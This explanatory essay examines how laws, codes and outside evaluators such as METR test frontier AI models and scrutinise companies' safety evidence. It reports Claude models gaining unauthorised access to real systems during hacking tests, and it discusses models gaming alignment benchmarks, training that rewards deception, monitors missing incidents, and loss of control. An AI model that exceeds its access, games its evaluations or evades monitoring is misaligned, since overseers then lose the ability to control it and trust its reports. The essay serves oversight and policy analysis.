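Most of the practical detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signing the code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a developer that follows neither the code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

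A company that had signed would have to handle the virus test roughly like this:

1. It tries to get the model's best performance, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it.
2. It writes a report for the AI Office that explains how it ran and scored the test, and how the score compares with any human results.
3. It justifies its view that the risk is acceptable, and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.
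4. It gives the AI Office the report by the release date, without redactions unless national security law requires them.
5. It has qualified outside evaluators run tests too.

The third step would supply information that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three model reports they examined in 2025. But the public may never see it, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could know that the model scored 70%, how the judge marked it and what would change the company's conclusion, while the public reads only that biological risk remains acceptable.

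The five random samples are a good idea, but five is too few to reveal much about a judge model. If the judge marks 10% of answers wrongly, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five contains an error. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any important test.

The code also gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have relied on other tests to comply.

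If the virus questions turn out to have leaked into the training data, the company may have to update its report. The code requires an update when new developments seriously weaken the case that the risk is acceptable, including evidence that a test result poorly predicts behaviour outside the test.

### When a similar score reduces the duties

Benchmark scores can also help exempt a company from some of these duties. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference, the company doesn't have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary. One condition is that the new model doesn't score higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, apart from "a negligible margin of error". The company must also have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk.

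The new model in the example scored four points higher than the old one. With 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 0.70 × 0.30 / 300 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 300 ) ≈ 0.038

so the 95% interval runs from 3.5 points worse to 11.5 points better, if the two models' answers are independent. The company could argue that a gap of four points may be pure chance. That would be a bad argument, because it would reward companies for using small tests. The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which suggests that doubt should count against the exemption. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better than the old one at these questions, the company would need a score about six and a half points below 66%. The code gives no such figure, so the AI Office will have to decide how much doubt is too much.

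Small increases could also add up. The code lets companies disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and an exempt model can become the reference for the next one. If four models in a row each gain two points, the total gain is eight. Whether that matters depends on how carefully the AI Office compares the latest model with the first.

### California's penalty for breaking one's own rules

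California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess their danger thresholds. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't require any particular test.

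When the company releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A sentence saying that tests of biological knowledge did not reach the company's threshold might be enough, even without the 70% or the number of questions. The company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

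The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework.

That last rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises to withhold any model scoring above 65% on the virus test would break the law by releasing this one. If it promised only to consider all the evidence, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. xAI's framework still included a 50% limit on the honesty test MASK when SB 53 took effect, and the company dropped the limit six months later. No evidence shows that the law was the reason, but xAI is now less likely to violate it. A developer that makes a material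 change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for that justification.

To prevent vagueness, the EU's code requires risk tiers to be "measurable" and defined by what a model can do, but companies still choose the tiers themselves.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

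### Whether the laws define valid evidence

Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that such laws create a measurement problem. If a law requires an evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers keep "substantial discretion over which prompt sets, scorers, thresholds, and reporting choices" support their claims. Their paper cites Article 55 and SB 53 but not the EU's code.

In its findings, California's legislature called for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law requires only summaries of assessments that each company designs. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice in these disclosures, so a reporting standard such as STREAM remains optional. Suppose a company used two judge models to mark a model's answers to questions about viruses, and one gave 70% and the other 80%. The company could summarise only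 the lower result. The law's ban on misleading statements might cover this omission, but the Attorney General would first have to find out that the higher result existed.

They are also right about Article 55 taken alone, since "standardised protocols" means little when the protocols aren't named. The code answers part of the criticism by requiring evaluations to have "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility", and its glossary explains each term. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test, and a company might show it with "large enough sample sizes" or by keeping test data out of training. External validity concerns behaviour outside the test, and the company might document how the test differs from real conditions. For reproducibility, it might give the AI Office its test data and code. The code also calls for "all results of model evaluations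 relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so the company would have to report the 80% as well.

But the glossary introduces its lists with "may be shown by, e.g.", which makes every item on them optional. It doesn't specify how many questions are enough. It suggests reporting how well human annotators agree, but not how accurate a judge model is. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the share of the same answers rated unsafe ranged from 12% to 97% depending on the scorer. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", which it defines as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess risk. The companies therefore help to set the standard that the AI Office will apply to them.

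EU law specifies in general terms what counts as valid evidence, but a company can't look up whether its 300 questions and its judge are good enough. Much depends on how the AI Office interprets the code, and outsiders will find its interpretation hard to follow because the Act keeps companies' submissions confidential.

### Guidance from government institutes

Official guidance is more specific about testing, but following it is voluntary. In the United States, the main document on benchmarks is CAISI's January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2. International guidance published in July still linked to the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared. The draft could gain some legal force through SB 53, which requires frameworks to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A company that wrote "we follow NIST AI 800-2" in its framework would have to do so under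 California law.

The international guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU and the United States. In February 2026 the network's coordinator, the UK's AISI, published the guidance in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should define the purpose of a test before running it, describe methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

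The members had not agreed on what evaluators should keep secret, what to prioritise on a small budget, or how to test a whole product rather than a model. They also left open whether a test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The risk model question is perhaps the most important one for the virus test, because a score of 70% is alarming only if correct answers would help an attacker.

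The network's first best-practice document followed in July at a meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document recommends checking judge models against human verdicts on a representative sample, which the EU's glossary doesn't mention. It also recommends reporting any sign that a model recognised the test.

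Following some of the advice can make the final score less precise. If the company tuned its prompts on 70–80% of its 300 questions, as the network suggests starting with, only 60 to 90 would remain for the final score. The margin of error would grow from about five points to between nine and twelve. The network treats the split as a rule of thumb, though, and a company with thousands of questions could reserve far more of them for the final score.

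The document mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps novices. It wasn't written for tests like the burglary benchmark. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a score of 70% is dangerous.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute asks evaluators to be transparent by default and to publish at least the test's purpose, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It says evaluators should withhold dangerous questions and working attacks from the public, but could share them with governments or other trusted bodies. Developers may also need the details of a weakness to fix it.

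Bean and colleagues recommend publishing most of a benchmark's items, but the institute argues that only withholding a large proportion will substantially reduce the risk of contamination, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training material. Anthropic's experiment with look-alike dilemmas shows that a developer can do this. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

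### Whether to fix a standard now

The case for setting a standard quickly is that the laws already apply, and without one, companies are releasing models based on tests whose validity nobody has defined. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic setting, so voluntary practice alone isn't solving the problem. An article on the OECD's AI site, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, reports an emerging consensus that this gap "must be promptly closed".

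Khan and Hadfield-Menell propose that standards bodies require calibrated judge models, numbered versions of each test procedure, and claims no broader than the evidence. This is a fairly modest standard, since those bodies would not have to prescribe a particular benchmark or judge.

The argument for waiting to set a legal standard is that a bad one can be worse than none. The EU's code describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge". A legal pass mark on a test such as WMDP would have the same weaknesses as a fixed score in a company's policy, because models outgrow the test and developers can train for it. Canada's institute warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming. The network's members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

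These objections apply strongly to fixed tests and pass marks, but much less to fixed rules for reporting. Whatever test replaces WMDP, readers will need to know how many questions it had, who or what marked the answers, how often the marking was wrong and which results the company left out. Reporting rules will also need revision, especially for AI agents, whose results depend on tools and time limits that a simple quiz doesn't have. But the little time wasted by an outdated reporting rule is a smaller problem than an outdated pass mark that could let a dangerous model through.

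The Commission could introduce such rules without a new AI Act. Article 53 lets it respond to changes in technology by amending the list of information that developers must document. Such an amendment would help the AI Office more than the public, since the documentation is confidential.

### The proposed industry body

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting summarised in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis called for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing and proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

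Such a body could update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which would meet the main objection to fixing a standard now. It could also give every company's model the same virus questions with the same judge, so that scores from different developers would be comparable. But the companies would help design the tests for their own products. FINRA answers to a government agency and can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI body without comparable powers could report that a model had failed but couldn't stop its release.

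Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour by itself. Bogen said it also needs measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failures, a duty to fix them and clear responsibilities, or it could become "a checkbox exercise".

Congress may settle part of this before the industry body launches. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. The companies were still in talks about the industry body in mid-September, and there has been no sign of a launch since.

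## Outside reviews of companies' safety evidence

Some companies let outsiders examine the evidence behind their safety claims before any law required it. Anthropic has done this with its risk reports since 2025. The latest, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend; automated AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the chapter on misalignment and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

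### What Anthropic claimed and what METR concluded

Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models concerned are mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

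Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, most of which concern the models' abilities, their alignment, or safeguards. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it "very unlikely" that severe, hidden misalignment affects a model's behaviour throughout. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

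Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

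METR's reason for judging the risk low matters more than the verdict, because a model's abilities are the part of the argument most likely to change. If good alignment training made a model safe, a more capable successor with the same training might be safe too, but if the model is safe only because it isn't good enough at causing harm, each new model needs a fresh assessment. METR's review appeared on 20 October, three months after the period it covers, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accurately sums up the review as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", but someone who read only the heading wouldn't know that the low-risk finding goes out of date quickly.

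Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The same reasoning applies as to a saturated test. Suppose the methods lead to a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict then multiplies the odds of a high risk by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who initially put the chance of a high risk at one in five would still put it at about one in seven.

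### The examples that the public can't read

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Weaker monitoring also changes what a clean record means. If monitors catch a share *c* of serious incidents, the expected number they miss is

missed = found × (1 − *c*) / *c*

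Suppose they have found 20 incidents. They have probably missed about one if they catch 95% of all incidents, and about 13 if they catch only 60%. The public record shows 20 incidents in both cases, so readers have to rely on whatever evidence they have about *c*, the share of incidents caught. The withheld examples provided this kind of evidence.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. But readers of the public version got a more favourable picture than METR did, and without the review they would have had no reason to suspect it. They can now lower their confidence in the monitoring, but they can't tell by how much or check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

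A company could fix part of this without revealing anything dangerous. For each important redaction, it could say, or let the reviewer say, whether the missing material strengthens or weakens the company's case. SecureBio already does something similar when it says whether redactions affect its conclusions.

### More access, more redaction

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording, clarifications and some of the review's methodology after hearing from the company. Under later terms, announced on 15 October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions,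 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results under high access came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

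Anthropic could have blocked the earlier review, but it was published in full. Its reviewers had seen only one document, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The later reviewers had far better access, but the public version of their review leaves out most of its best evidence. As reviewers gain access to more confidential material, readers have to take more of their conclusions on trust.

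METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That helps, but much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Readers have more reason to want to see such evidence for themselves than evidence that points clearly one way.

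METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but could not say definitely whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that they had, but agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that only a reviewer with access to more than the summary could have spotted.

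METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated much of its research might not announce it.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

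In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks reviewers should spend less effort certifying companies' claims because those claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra is concerned with loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human oversight or seize power. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk, so a reviewer could confirm every claim and still miss the main danger.

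Two of Anthropic's claims illustrate the difficulty. One is that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose these mean probabilities of 2% and 60%. The chance of having such a model without effective safeguards is then

0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

If the first probability should have been 10% instead of 2%, the result is 4%. A reviewer can check the multiplication, but there is no settled way to measure which probability is right. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

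Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on the investigators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

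Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, since they can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one when a reviewer publishes only a verdict.

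The Next Web's article gives some support to the idea that readers may weigh a report's evidence differently from the company that published it. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over about 11 months. Most press coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. The Next Web argued that the missing filters were more serious, which it could do because Anthropic had disclosed them.

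METR's own work falls short of Cotra's ideal, as Cotra acknowledges. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report had an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code. Cotra still believes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. That may be right for the events themselves, but if METR used the prompts to have a model search or classify records, their wording could have affected the findings, as a judge model's instructions affect a violation rate.

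The best objection to Cotra's proposal is that some evidence about risk is also commercially valuable. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping other developers go faster, and faster competitors could increase the risk. This argument justifies hiding figures on how much AI speeds up research better than it justifies hiding how well a monitor works, because a rival that copied a better monitor would become safer.

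Most people also can't assess a 186-page report themselves, so they need somebody's verdict. Cotra's proposal still lets reviewers give one, as METR does. It mainly changes what they have to publish alongside the verdict.

### Two sets of terms for evaluators

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The evaluators and the companies then published their own ideas about how this should work.

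AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose experiment crossed five safety benchmarks. Four days later, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

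| | Evaluators' letter | OpenAI's principles | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged staff, except for data about customers and other third parties | Enough to challenge the company's assumptions and find risks it missed | Employee-like |
| Publication | Evaluators keep full editorial control; time-limited redaction for a short list of reasons | The company gets time to fix problems first and may request redactions | No veto; the company may require some redactions |
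| Independence | No ownership, no other significant business with the company, no pay that depends on findings | Assessors reach their own conclusions | No equity, no financial or operational dependence |

The letter sets conditions on money and control because an evaluator who earns more for a good result has a reason to find one, and an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish may leave out a criticism without being asked. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They want each company to use several organisations and let them disagree in public, since a single evaluator may lack the expertise for some risks.

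The request for the same access as senior staff matters because a company that selects the documents also decides which questions an evaluator can answer. METR's October reviewers could find that Anthropic's report was inadequate, but they could not search the company's files for better evidence.

Companies have good reasons for wanting limits. Anthropic points out that some of its information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The case for OpenAI's repair period is strongest for attacks on safeguards. If an assessor finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, publishing the prompt before OpenAI blocks it would put people in danger.

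If the repair period had no deadline, a company could block publication indefinitely by saying the fix wasn't ready. The letter's time limit would prevent this, and the two positions are compatible if the parties agree on a date in advance. After that date, the evaluator could publish the finding without the dangerous details, even if the problem remained.

A company could use the time to train the model on cases similar to the evaluator's, which would make a repeat of the test as misleading as it was in Anthropic's experiment. The evaluator should therefore publish the original result next to the later one and include at least some new cases in the repeat test.

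OpenAI's document partly addresses Cotra's complaint about vague claims. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and must state what risk remains. OpenAI wants several assessors to examine these cases, including whether staff followed the stated conditions and whether training rewards deception. Assessors would then have more definite claims to check, but only once OpenAI publishes claims that meet its definition. They would also have to look for risks that no claim mentions.

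### Who pays, and whether evaluators are independent

METR, a non-profit that relies on donations, has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free model access and compute credits. This meets the letter's condition that pay must not depend on findings.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, another non-profit, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so it seems to fail the letter's condition that reviewers have no other significant business with the company. An unfavourable finding could damage a product that Accenture helps to sell, though that doesn't mean Accenture will go easy on Anthropic.

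Several signatories also have an interest in the proposal, because they lead evaluation organisations that would gain work and influence if every leading developer had to embed evaluators. The letter calls for reliable funding for evaluators but does not say where it should come from. If all the developers had to pay into a shared fund, evaluators' income would depend less on any one company's goodwill, but somebody would have to decide who receives the money.

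Besides money, social ties and earlier work can bias a reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. A financial auditor with ties like these might have to withdraw. METR also proposed the kind of safety policy that Anthropic's risk reports are based on, so it is partly assessing its own idea.

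METR's published reviews are mixed evidence of its independence. It called a report "far from adequate" while Anthropic had the power to block the review, which would be surprising from a reviewer under the company's influence. But it accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in May, October and November. METR may have been right every time, and each review states its disagreements, but readers can't compare these verdicts with those of a reviewer who has the same access and no ties to the company.

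Gyges' other two objections are harder to answer. One is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and their findings can lead to penalties. METR can publish criticism, which matters to a company that wants a reputation for safety, but it can't stop a release.

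The other objection, that METR has too few people, is plausible given the number of records. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models did in tests, training and other work. If each of METR's six embedded staff read 100 transcripts every working day, they would need more than 3,000 years to read them all. In practice they have to sample the transcripts or have AI models search them, and if they use Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude, it might overlook some.

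### Whether companies act on the findings

The same search shows that a review can have an effect before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. That discovery prompted the much larger search, which found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity.

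Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they were probably more similar to one another than to a new kind of incident.

The best evidence on how companies respond in general comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results that, judged by developers' own safety policies, pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models.

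Under stricter criteria for significant risk, 179 findings remained. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a measure such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, and only one of these led to binding action.

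The 86% may overstate how many findings companies ignored, because it would include weaknesses that developers fixed quietly. Companies often have little reason to credit the person who embarrassed them. The share of findings that led to a fix is therefore at least 14% and could be much higher. Casper also signed the evaluators' letter and so had a public position on the question. Still, the result shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding changed anything, which is nearly as bad as companies ignoring the findings for a public that wants to rely on these reviews.

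The definition of a response also excludes changes to the companies' documents, where METR seems to have had more success. After its May review, METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of the February report. It had expected the same after a March review of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Correcting a flawed argument is worthwhile, but it makes the model safer only if the company also does something differently.

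Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against treating the recent promises of access as sufficient. The November assessment is an example, since METR had extensive access but the public saw little of the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

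Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A simple response procedure could give a company, say, 60 days to state publicly whether it accepts each serious finding, what it has changed and how somebody could check the change, or why it disagrees. The 179 findings over three and a half years would have required about one public reply a week across the industry.
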